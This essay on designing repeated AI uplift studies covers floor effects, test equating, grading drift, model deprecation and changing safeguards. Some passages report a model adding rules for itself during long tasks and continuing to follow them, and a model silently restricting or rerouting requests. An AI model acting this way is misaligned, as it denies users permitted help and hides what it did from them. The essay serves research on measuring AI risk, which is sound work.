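The Active Site trial had an unexpected floor effect. Its planners assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same arms, which was still too optimistic. Cloning was the biggest surprise, since pilot simulations had suggested a 58.5% success rate without AI and the actual rate was 18%. A small pilot may therefore not be enough to set a task's difficulty. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots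 or more time for participants to finish.

Consider what a second wave of the same size could detect. If the control level stays at 6.6% and a better model doubles success in the AI arm from 5.2% to 10.4%, eight people in that arm will complete the sequence instead of four. The chance of detecting this change in uplift is only about 14%. For an 80% chance, the AI arm would have to reach roughly 24%, nearly five times its 2025 level. (The usual formula is rough with so few successes, but better methods would not rescue the comparison.)

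According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. With a control success rate of 6.6%, a fivefold uplift means that 33% of the AI arm succeed. A second wave of the same size would almost certainly detect a rise that large, but it would probably miss the smaller rises before it, which would give the earliest warning.

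Floor effects are worse when an outcome requires several successes. If three independent tasks each have a success rate of 30%, only 2.7% of people complete all three. At 60% each, 22% do, and at 90%, 73% do. Both improvements raise the success rate on each task by 30 percentage points, but the first raises the combined rate by 19 points and the second by 51. A reader who sees only the combined rate may conclude that progress has suddenly accelerated.

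The same people in the trial must have tended to succeed at several tasks, which softens this effect. If success at each task had been independent, only about 1% of the control arm would have completed the sequence. The combined outcome cannot be the only one measured, but it is still worth keeping in every wave because someone who fails at any step has not made a virus.

### Scoring partial progress

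The simplest remedy for a floor effect is to give credit for part of a task. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task that was easier to reach than full success. On RNA quantification, 18% of the AI arm reached the milestone, compared with 9% of the control arm. On cell culture the figures were 75% and 64%, and on virus production both were 13%. The milestones came fairly late in each task, so people who nearly reached them got the same score as people who hardly started.

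Hong and colleagues therefore also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, beginning with the participant's own report of having started. For every step except the last step of cloning, more people reached it in the AI arm than in the control arm. This is much weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate tests would be, because everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a small lead at the start can carry through the whole task. In its own summary, Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divided the tasks differently. A series therefore needs one list of steps, fixed before the second wave.

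To turn the steps into a single figure, researchers can record the furthest step that each participant reached and fit an ordinal regression. Write *Y* for the furthest step and *k* for any particular step. The model is

$$\frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)} = a_k \times R^{\,x}$$

where *x* is 1 for someone with AI and 0 for someone without. The number *a*ₖ is the odds of getting at least as far as step *k* without AI, and *R* is an odds ratio that applies to every step. Suppose *R* is 1.5. If half the control arm reach an early step, 60% of the AI arm will reach it. If 10% of the control arm reach a late step, about 14% of the AI arm will. Every participant contributes to the estimate of *R*, including those who never finish, which is why this method can detect effects that a count of successes misses. In the trial, the probability that *R* was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task.

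The weakness is the assumption that *R* is the same at every step. In cloning, AI seems to have helped people start but not finish, perhaps because the models often gave wrong answers when the task required detailed sequence analysis. If the next generation of models fixes that problem, the change will appear mainly in the last steps, and a single odds ratio will understate it. Researchers should publish the share of participants in each arm who reached each step, so readers can see at which steps AI has become more helpful.

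Researchers can also measure how long people take to finish a task. Some people never finish, so researchers can't take a plain average of finishing times, but they can count those people as having taken the whole study period. If two people finish on days 20 and 30 of a 50-day study and two never finish, the result is (20 + 30 + 50 + 50)/4 = 37.5 days. Statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time. For cell culture it was 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 with it, a gap of six days (p = 0.02). For virus production, where few people succeeded in either arm, the gap was only 1.4 days, well within what chance could produce. Timing the final success is therefore little help when few people succeed, though researchers can time each intermediate step in the same way.

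Completion times are comparable between waves only if the study lasts equally long and releases the tasks on the same schedule. Participants in the trial could work on several tasks at once, so a late finish may only mean that someone chose to do other things first. They also had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. A future model that helped only with cell culture would let more people attempt virus production, so the success rate there could rise even if the model didn't help with that task. Researchers could prevent this by giving everyone the necessary materials at the start of each task, but they would then learn less about whether people can carry their own work from one stage to the next.

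Partial scores also don't show how much the progress matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible. It is also possible that AI helps people over the easy obstacles and leaves them stuck at the hard one. Only a wave in which more people fully succeed can show whether completing the intermediate steps was a good predictor of success.

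### Tasks that become too easy

Micropipetting already has the opposite problem. Because 78% of people succeed without AI, uplift can't exceed 22 percentage points. For cell culture the limit is 45 points. If the AI arms approach 100% on these tasks while the control arms' success rate also rises, measured uplift will fall from wave to wave even though the models are improving.

Written tasks can reach a ceiling quickly. According to the METR post, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025, and models seem to overtake experts on most such benchmarks within months. In the study of computer-based biology tasks by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did better than experts on some tasks. Once that happens, a scale that runs from novice to expert can't measure further improvement.

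It is sensible to choose tasks with a wide range of difficulty at the start, including some that almost nobody can do yet. The hardest tasks provide very little information in the first wave, but they become useful later, when the others are too easy to show further change. Researchers can then compare new results on the hard tasks with those from earlier years, which would be impossible if they had added the tasks only at that point.

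Researchers can also raise the ceiling of an existing task by recording how long people took, how many attempts they needed and how good the product was, even when everyone succeeds. In the cell culture task, successful participants needed a median of three attempts in the AI arm and four in the control arm. The protocol should name these measures from the beginning.

### How tasks wear out

A task's difficulty can change even if its wording stays the same, for example when study materials are published. Hong and colleagues published their pass marks, list of steps and analysis code, as good practice for a single study requires. In a second wave, participants in either arm could find these materials with an ordinary search.

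A more serious problem arises when task materials enter the training data of later models. Only the AI arm benefits, so the leak looks like an improvement in the models. A bridging arm with the old model does not correct for this, because the old model predates the leak and the gap between the two models still includes whatever the new one memorised.

To estimate how much leakage inflates scores, researchers can keep some versions of the tasks secret. Suppose people with the new model outscore people with the old one by 20 points on the published versions and by 12 points on the secret ones. If the versions are otherwise equivalent, about 8 of the 20 points come from leakage. The secret versions can leak too, because participants type them into the developer's system, so researchers should get a written commitment that the developer will not train on those conversations.

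Physical tasks are less vulnerable to leaks than written ones. A participant who knows the pass mark for cell culture still has to keep the cells alive, and general instructions for standard techniques were on the web long before the trial. Cloning is more vulnerable because it has specific correct answers, which a model could memorise or a participant could pass on.

Talk among participants is harder to trace. Active Site put the two arms in separate rooms, blocked email and messaging on the study's devices, and prohibited study outside the sessions. Those measures protect a single wave, but if researchers return to the same universities two years later, some recruits will know people who took part before. Tips from past participants tend to reach both arms and can bring the control arm close to the ceiling, which lowers measured uplift. Leakage into training data raises it, so a trend could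 look stable because the two errors cancel out.

Tasks also age because the world around them changes, even if their wording stays identical. Beaton and Chromy (2007), who analysed decades of American school test results in *Partitioning NAEP Trend Data*, warn that questions can become more or less relevant to students and their curricula, with subtle effects on average scores. For laboratory tasks, a manufacturer might stop selling a kit, or a new instrument might automate the step at which most people used to fail.

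Outsiders cannot judge a trial if its tasks are secret. According to the METR post, methods must be transparent so that policymakers can interpret the results. A workable compromise is to publish the scoring method and a few example tasks, let an independent body inspect the tasks still in use, and release each task after its last use. Dual-use tasks would need some secrecy in any case. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks before it published.

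### Parallel versions and equating

When a task can no longer be reused, researchers can replace it with a parallel version that requires the same skills but has different answers. No two versions have exactly the same difficulty, however carefully experts match them. If wave 1 uses version X and wave 2 uses version Y, a difference in difficulty looks like a change in people or models.

The cleanest solution is to randomly assign participants in the same wave to one of the two versions. Any gap between the two groups' scores then reflects the difference in difficulty. This requires many participants, because random error in that gap carries over into the measured trend.

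If X is too compromised to use again, researchers can link the waves through anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in both. Statistical equating then converts scores on one version to the scale of the other. The simplest method assumes that a person's odds of success equal their skill divided by the difficulty of the task (the Rasch model). For illustration, treat each arm as if all its members were equally skilled, and suppose the control arms have these success rates:

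| | Wave 1 control | Wave 2 control |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor task | 50% | 60% |
| Version X | 50% | not used |
| Version Y | not used | 50% |

On the anchor task, the odds of success rose from 1 to 1.5, so the people in wave 2 are 1.5 times as skilled on this scale. Without AI, they would also have had odds of 1.5 on version X, or a success rate of 60%. Their success rate on version Y was 50%, so Y must be 1.5 times as hard. Suppose 70% of the wave 2 AI arm succeeded on Y, which is odds of 2.33. On X their odds would have been 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, or a success rate of 78%. Uplift in wave 2 is therefore 20 points on version Y and 18 points on the scale of version X, and the 18-point figure is the one to compare with wave 1.

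School testing relies heavily on methods of this family, but their main assumption, that a task is equally hard for everyone apart from differences in skill, is doubtful in an uplift study because AI does not make every task easier by the same amount. In the Active Site trial, people without AI did better at cloning than at virus production (18% against 12%), while people with AI did slightly worse at cloning than at virus production (16% against 18%). The numbers are small enough that this reversal could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the models were poor at sequence analysis. So the conversion from Y to X that is right for the control arm may be wrong for the AI arm, and the one that is right for one model may be wrong for the next.

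The best protection is to use several anchor tasks and calculate the trend both on those alone and on the full set. Anchors become unreliable faster than other tasks because they appear in every wave, so researchers should also compare them with one another. If success rises by 30 points on one anchor but by only 5 on the others, two likely explanations are that the task leaked and that the model learned one particular skill. Researchers should specify in the protocol beforehand when they will drop an anchor, because dropping whichever one looks odd can easily produce the trend they expected.

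### When an unchanged question gives a different answer

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tracked how well American children read since 1971, but its anchors failed in 1986. The average scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply between 1984 and 1986 that the officials in charge did not believe the result, and NAEP delayed its report. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that 13-year-olds showed no such fall, that scores in other subjects looked normal, and that neither commercial test publishers nor state officials had seen anything similar.

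In the first investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control but did not find the cause. They could not rule out the many small changes in how NAEP had run the test, or estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

A panel of experts then examined the changes. As Rothman (1988) recounts in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and asked pupils more questions about their background. The panel thought both changes might have hurt weaker readers in particular, because the gap between low and high scorers had widened. It also suspected the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, believed instead that the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move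 away from phonics.

NAEP needed new data to make progress, so in 1988 it gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similar students scored 8 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 test. The new test would then account for 8 points of a 10-point fall between 1984 and 1986, and a change in the students would account for only 2.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the full analysis as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Most of the apparent fall probably came from NAEP putting the old questions in a different context. The researchers still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986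 scores out of its published trend.

According to NCES, the US government's centre for education statistics, a question has a context effect when the answers depend on where it appears in the test booklet. NAEP's technical guide *Context Effects* concludes that changes in context and time pressure can cause errors too large to allow small changes over time to be measured. Researchers could easily make similar changes in an uplift study by adding a survey before the first task, reordering the tasks, or dropping a warm-up exercise that had taught participants something useful.

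Zwick and colleagues gave testers a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. When NAEP modernised its long-term test in 2004, it ran the old form alongside the new one, as its *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes. An uplift series can do the same if its organisers have kept every document, form and schedule from the earlier waves.

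NAEP was also lucky that its error made scores fall. Nobody expected children's reading to collapse in two years, so people looked for a fault. Most people expect uplift from AI to rise, so a false rise of the same size, caused by a change in the test, would probably pass without an investigation. That is a good reason to run the old and new forms together whenever the form changes, not only after a surprising result.

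### Keeping the grading constant

The Active Site trial relied mostly on laboratory instruments for scoring, which leaves less room for judgement than grading essays does. The researchers still changed some of the standards. On the second day, they added an easier micropipetting target so that more people could go on to the later tasks. They lowered one requirement for the cloning milestone before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, but before they knew which participants had AI access, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic.

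These decisions are defensible within one trial because they applied to both arms, but making them afresh for each wave would make results hard to compare across a series. Hong and colleagues set the new pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. If researchers do the same in a later wave with more skilled staff, the pass mark will rise, and fewer participants will pass with the same quality of work. The second wave should therefore use the first wave's pass mark. Researchers should also store every raw measurement so that they can apply any pass mark, old or new, to all the waves.

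Many uplift studies ask participants for written plans or answers, which people have to grade. Graders may become stricter as they see better work, or more lenient as they tire, and a new team may interpret the same instructions differently. A fixed rubric helps, particularly if it describes observable features and includes sample answers for each score. But a later model may suggest a sound method that the rubric doesn't credit, which would make the AI arm's scores too low. If researchers add that method to the rubric, they need to rescore the old answers with the new version.

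To measure drift in grading, researchers can mix a random sample of wave 1 answers with the new answers, remove dates and other clues, and have the current graders mark them all. Suppose the original wave 1 averages were 40 without AI and 55 with AI, an uplift of 15 points, and the current graders give the same answers 42 and 61, an uplift of 19. If uplift in wave 2 is 25 points, it has grown by 6 points, not the 10 points calculated from the original scores. The sample must include answers from both arms. Subtracting the control level cancels drift that affects all answers equally, but graders may have become more or less generous specifically towards the smooth, well-organised prose that AI produces.

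This check requires fairly little regrading. If the differences between old and new marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, regrading 100 answers from each arm gives the drift in uplift to within about 3 points. Graders may still recognise the newer answers by their style or the products they mention. Researchers can ask them to guess the wave and arm of each answer, and see whether they do better than chance. Physical samples are harder to regrade because most do not keep for two years. The best substitute is to save images and instrument readings, and to measure the same reference standard in every wave.

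An AI grader can mark thousands of answers, and if the model is frozen, it applies the same standard in every wave, at least on average over repeated runs. Scores can shift if the developer withdraws the grader or the researchers switch to a better one. A stronger grader may detect errors that the old one missed, which lowers scores, or accept unusual but correct answers that the old one rejected, which raises them. It may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. If the grader and the model under test come from the same developer and both are replaced between waves, this bias could account for part of the apparent rise in uplift.

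An openly downloadable model is the safer choice of grader, because the researchers can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. When they change graders, the old and new graders should both mark all the answers from at least one wave, and human experts should mark a sample from each arm without seeing either set of scores. If the old grader is no longer available, the new one has to regrade every earlier wave from the stored answers.

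## Fixing the model and the interface, or letting them change

A protocol that names only the model doesn't specify much of the AI arm's working conditions. Two people with the same model can get very different help if one has a plain chat window and the other has an agent, a program in which the model works through many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser. The interface is everything between the user and the model, and it can change as much between two waves as the model does.

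### What the AI arm receives

| Component | How it can change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot (a frozen version that researchers can call again unchanged) | The developer retires it, or a product switches to a newer one | Exact identifier for every session |
| Reasoning budget (how long the model works on a problem before replying) | Default settings change, or replies get slower | Setting, waiting times, length of replies |
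| System prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see) | The developer rewrites it without notice | Full text where available, and date |
| Tools and search | New tools appear, or a search engine changes its results | List of tools, every use of them |
| File and image input | The interface accepts new formats | Accepted formats, every upload |
| Safeguards | Filters become stricter or looser, or send some questions to another model | Whether they are active, every refusal and rerouting |
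| Usage limits | The same subscription buys more or less use | Plan, and each time a participant reaches the limit |
| Training for users | Old lessons do not cover new tools | Materials and hours |

A larger reasoning budget usually improves answers, but it makes participants wait longer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, a blog post by O'Shei (2026), reports measurements from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the firm's index, but it took an average of 45 minutes per task and more than four minutes to begin a reply. In a four-hour session, the length that Active Site used, a participant could fit in only five such tasks one after another. Most questions from novices are probably shorter than these benchmark tasks, but a time limit that was generous for one model may still be tight for its successor.

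Usage limits can change even if researchers buy everyone the same subscription in each wave. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for a $200-a-month Claude plan. The plan allows $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5, at the prices Anthropic charges software developers, but only $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2. Participants who moved to Fable 5.2, the stronger model, would have an allowance worth about a fifth as much. Some would run out in the middle of a task, and others would ration their questions.

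Researchers sometimes cannot keep a setting the same. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, an October 2026 version of the API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model) removed "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Requests that specify a temperature now return an error.

Image input may matter a lot in laboratory studies. A novice in wave 1 had to describe a failing cell culture in words, while a novice in wave 2 can send the model a photograph. Training participants is a smaller problem. If wave 1 participants had a four-hour introduction to a chat window and wave 2 participants use an agent, researchers can keep either the length or the content of the training the same, but not both.

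### Safeguards on or off

In biology, safeguards could easily outweigh every other item in the table. LatchBio, a biology software company, compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on its own benchmarks and found that Fable 5.1 refused a wide range of biological queries, answering only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. LatchBio saw better reasoning in the answers Fable 5.1 did give, but found the improvement hard to quantify because the two models had attempted different numbers of problems of differing difficulty.

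A person can rephrase a refused question or look elsewhere, so refusals would probably reduce uplift by less than these figures suggest. Still, a series that used the public version each time could show falling uplift while the models got better at biology.

Researchers therefore have to choose whether to test with safeguards active, which measures how much the public product helps people, or inactive, which measures how much the model could help someone if the safeguards failed. Both measurements are useful, but a series must use the same one throughout to show a trend.

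The UK's AI Security Institute took the second approach in a test of models working alone. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had successive OpenAI models, without the guardrails used in the public versions, try to break into the same simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Because the guardrails were absent throughout, changes in them cannot explain the improvement. A study with human participants could have the same advantage only if the developer agreed to provide this access in every wave.

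The Active Site trial also ran without safety classifiers. If its organisers could get only public versions for a second wave, they would need a later wave with one arm with safeguards and one without to connect the two sets of results.

### Changes in the middle of a wave

The AI can also change while participants are using it. Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges and rate only this one as having little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial. One of their interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, began to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The developer had updated it, and the team could no longer access the earlier snapshot.

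Some restrictions on a model are harder to notice than refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on some questions about language-model research, and did not tell users when a restriction affected an answer. After complaints, the company withdrew the hidden restrictions within days and promised to notify users whenever it blocked or redirected a request, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). It had also planned to send some questions about biology, chemistry and cyber security to a less powerful model. In an uplift study on those subjects, some of the AI arm's help could come from a model that the protocol doesn't name.

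Infobae also describes a fault that Anthropic calls excess caution. During a long task, Claude may set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. This would presumably affect participants who keep one conversation going for weeks more than those who start a new one each day, so the protocol should specify which they do.

How much an update harms a study depends on who receives it. If everyone in the AI arm gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, as Paskov and colleagues point out, but the study now measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the new version before others, people in the same arm receive different treatments. Both problems are more likely in longer studies.

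Rolling recruitment makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose half the participants finish before an update and have an uplift of 30 points, while the other half start after it and have an uplift of 10 because the model now refuses more. The study will report an uplift of 20 points, which is not correct for either version.

Researchers can best keep the model and interface fixed by building their own interface and connecting it to a named snapshot through the API. They then control the system prompt and the tools, though the developer may still change the filters. If the study is about a commercial product, researchers should at least turn off automatic updates where they can and record the product's version each day.

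They should also save every message and reply with its time, the model identifier, any tool the model used and any refusal notice. Session identifiers are worth saving too, because Anthropic has asked affected users for theirs to check whether one of the withdrawn restrictions had been active.

To detect silent changes, the team can send the same test questions every day through the interface that participants use. These should include ordinary questions, to check the quality of answers, and harmless questions close to the subject of the study, to check for refusals. Suppose 40 questions a day normally produce two refusals. If the number rises to eight a day for a week, the total is 56 refusals instead of 14, an increase far too large to be due to chance. The team can then find the date of the change and compare participants' results before and after it.

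The protocol should state in advance what researchers will do if the model or interface changes during the study. If the change is small, they can continue and report results for the periods before and after it. If the model under test is no longer available or now refuses most questions, it is better to stop recruiting and treat the remaining participants as a separate group.

### Holding the interface fixed, or using the best one

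Between waves, researchers can keep the old interface and replace only the model. Any gain in a side-by-side test then comes from the model. But a developer may have trained the newer model to work as an agent, with files, a browser and hours of working time, and it can use few of those skills in an old chat window. Merali's larger experiment, which used a plain text chat, had the same limitation.

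Alternatively, each wave can use the best interface available for its model. This is closer to what people will use, but it combines improvements from the model with improvements from the interface.

Letting the model and interface change can also disrupt the measurements. METR first found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20%, using data from early 2025, and began a larger trial with the latest tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data are unreliable, mainly because of who was willing to take part. The interface caused a lesser problem, because some developers now ran several agents at once and the researchers could no longer tell how long each task had taken. Some developers had also begun to choose tasks that suited agents (METR, 2026).

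To separate the model from the interface, researchers can test every combination at the same time, with participants randomly assigned to four arms. Suppose these percentages succeed:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

Moving from the old model in the old interface to the new model in the new one raises success by 40 points. The new interface adds 15 points with the old model (45 − 30), and the new model adds 10 points in the old interface (40 − 30). The other 15 points appear only when people have both:

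(70 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 15

Perhaps the new interface lets the model run its own checks, and only the new model is good enough to learn from them. These figures are performance levels with AI assistance, but all four arms are compared with the same control arm, so uplift also rises by 40 points.

The last 15 points appear only when both the model and the interface change, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two. If researchers replace the model first and the interface second, the model appears to add 10 points and the interface 30. In the opposite order, the interface appears to add 15 and the model 25. Two reports on the same data could therefore credit the model with different gains, one with 10 points and the other with 25.

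The joint gain does not depend on the choice of scale in this example. Adding the separate gains predicts a success rate of 55% with both improvements. Multiplying the ratios predicts 60%, and multiplying the odds ratios predicts 56%. All three are well below 70%.

Measuring the joint gain takes as many people as measuring a change in uplift between two waves. Detecting the 15-point joint gain with 80% power takes about 350 people per arm, or 1,400 in all. Detecting the 40-point gap between the oldest and newest combinations takes only about 25 per arm. With 98 people per arm, a joint gain estimate of 15 points would have a margin of about 20 points either way.

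If money is short, the old model in the new interface is probably the arm to drop, since an older model may be unable to operate the newer tools. The other three arms still show what the new model adds in a plain chat window (10 points) and what the new interface adds on top of that (30 points).

To judge present risk, researchers should take their main result from tests with each generation's best interface, because someone planning harm would have no reason to use an outdated chat window. An arm with the fixed interface can help explain any change. If researchers can run only the best-interface arm, they should attribute any rise in uplift to the whole system rather than to the model.

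### METR's fixed-task pilot

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 30 November 2026) compares two models in a way that avoids some of the problems in METR's developer trials. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

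Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed roughly 4.4 hours of active work to match the performance that participants with the older model, Opus 4.6, had reached by the end of eight hours. This is a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

Under this design, nobody has to work without AI, so people who would refuse to can still take part. Participants can't pick tasks that suit their tools. Because performance can keep improving for the whole eight hours, the result does not depend on whether a few people cross a pass mark.

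Every participant in the pilot had a model, so the 1.8 is a ratio between two assisted groups and does not measure uplift over having no AI. It would be the same whether people without AI took 16 hours or 6 hours to reach the same performance. If they took 16 hours, Opus 4.6 would make them twice as fast and Fable 5 about 3.6 times as fast. If they took 6 hours, Opus 4.6 would slow them down and Fable 5 would make them about 1.4 times as fast.

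A control arm would settle this, but people without AI might not reach the required performance within eight hours. Researchers could give them more time or compare all the groups at an easier level of performance, though the speed-up may differ between levels. For example, if everyone spends the first hour reading the script and the models can't shorten that, the remaining work takes 7 hours with Opus 4.6 and 3.4 with Fable 5, a speed-up of about 2.1.

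The outcome also counts only active human time, so if a model works for 45 minutes while its user does something else, that wait need not add to the total. This suits measuring how much labour AI saves. In a misuse study with a deadline, elapsed time matters too, and a slower model could look better on active time but worse on elapsed time.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating how long tasks would take without AI, as a cheaper way to include a no-AI comparison. The estimate for writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, is 80 hours. Whenever a new model came out, engineers would do the same set of tasks with the latest coding agent. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model.

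The level of uplift from such a series would be only as accurate as the estimates of how long tasks take without AI, but an error in those estimates does not affect the comparison between models. If a task is estimated to take 80 hours without AI, and takes two hours with one agent and one hour with the next, the estimated speed-ups are 40 and 80. If the true time without AI was 40 hours, the speed-ups should have been 20 and 40, but the newer agent is still twice as fast.

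Repeating a fixed task also measures only uplift on old tasks, a limit that applies to METR's pilot and to most of the protocols in this field. METR distinguishes this from uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially when AI leads people to change what they work on. Someone with a capable agent might replace the approach that the task represents with one that suits the agent better.

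METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts and does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views. The result covers only one task and one pair of models, too little to estimate a yearly rate. Infobae reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 to stay close to Opus 5.5 in language-model research, so if a repeat with later models showed no progress on a task like METR's, Anthropic's training choice could be the reason.

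For dual-use studies, the method seems most promising for tasks where quality can improve gradually, such as a written plan or a troubleshooting exercise. In a laboratory task where most participants never succeed, the two groups may not reach any common level of performance.

### When the old model is no longer available

METR's pilot could soon become impossible to repeat with both models. Anthropic promises to keep Opus 4.6 available only until 5 February 2027, less than ten weeks after METR published the result, and Fable 5 only until 9 June 2027, though either may stay available longer.

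By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired every model it offered during the Active Site trial in the summer of 2025. It retired Claude Opus 4, one of the models Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, in June 2026. Requests to these models through Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions they run, so a model may remain available there for a while.

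The 2025 Anthropic models that have been retired lasted 12 to 14 months from the date in their names. Researchers who run a wave every six months can therefore use the previous wave's model in a bridging arm, but those who wait two years between waves would need special arrangements to do so. Keeping one commercial model as an anchor in every wave for five years looks unrealistic.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The Active Site trial took 58 days from its first day to its last, so with the minimum notice, a trial of that length would have almost no time for recruitment. Researchers who plan to use an older model should check its earliest retirement date before scheduling a wave.

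Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes this as the company's first full retirement process. Anthropic has acknowledged that retiring models limits research, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. But a researcher planning a wave next year can use a retired model only if someone is willing to run it.

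Anthropic says it withdraws models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubts this. The commenter argues that most of the cost presumably comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month should take very little computing power, unless the necessary software is difficult to install. Another commenter asks how OpenAI manages to offer about a hundred models.

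The objection is persuasive for uplift studies, because serving a few hundred participants for a few weeks takes little computing capacity. Developers could bring back an old snapshot for each wave and switch it off afterwards. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, including a guarantee that a version will stay fixed throughout a study, identifiers for the whole configuration as well as the model, and access to snapshots through secure research environments. Researchers should ask for these in writing before wave 1, since the developer has less reason to agree once the first result is out.

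Access before release is too brief to replace this. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days to test its capabilities on five tasks. That is enough to test a model alone, but Active Site's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory.

### An open-weight model as a permanent reference

As with AI graders, researchers can avoid depending on developers by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They need to store the weights, the software that runs the model, the system prompt and the interface, and to check with a fixed set of questions that the model's answers are as good on a new computer. Web search would still change over time, so it is simplest to leave it out of the reference arm.

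An open-weight reference model shows how much people's results with the same AI have changed between waves, but it cannot show exactly how a retired commercial model would perform today. Suppose that in separate arms of wave 1, 35% of participants succeeded with an open-weight model and 40% with commercial model A. By wave 2, model A is no longer available, and 42% succeed with the same open-weight model and 65% with the new commercial model B.

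If model A's users had also gained 7 points, they would have reached 47%, and model B would be 18 points better. But people's growing skill may have helped them more with model A than with the open-weight model. If model A's users would have reached 50%, the true gap is 15 points. The indirect estimate also needs twice as many participants in each arm as a direct comparison of the same precision.

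A weak reference model may help users so little that they barely differ from the control arm, which would make growing skill at prompting hard to detect. A strong model is more informative, but it costs more to run and may still look primitive after two years to participants used to better tools, who may give up on it sooner. Researchers can reduce these problems by adding a newer open-weight model every few waves and running both at least once before dropping the old one.

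## Keeping the control group comparable

Even if researchers fix the model and the interface, uplift can change because the control arm changes. Protocols usually give this arm ordinary internet access, and what that includes changes from year to year. Search engines now show AI-written answers above the links, so control participants can get help from AI without opening a chatbot.

### How much AI the ordinary internet contains

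The best evidence of change comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), which ran the same 12,000 Google queries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, rose from 42% to 67%. The number of countries with AI Overviews rose from 7 to 229. Because the queries were identical, the increase must come from changes at Google, not from people searching differently.

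Search results for a whole subject can also change at once. Google's AI Overviews answered 1% of queries about Covid in 2024 and 66% in 2025. If Google expanded them in the same way for laboratory techniques between two waves, the control arm would get more help from AI even though the protocol had not changed.

Other studies report very different shares because they use different queries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found AI Overviews on about 18% of their Google searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026, but half of those queries were about sport. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found them on 84% of queries about baby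 care and pregnancy. These figures are weak evidence about growth, since football queries and medical queries would give different shares on the same day.

Novices in a laboratory trial probably type the kinds of queries that most often return AI answers. In Xu and colleagues' data, AI Overviews appeared on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 84.3% of those beginning with "how". *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports rates of 94.6% for a set of questions asking for simple explanations and 17.4% for shopping queries. Google says it holds back AI Overviews on dangerous topics, so they may appear less often for the most sensitive parts of a dual-use task.

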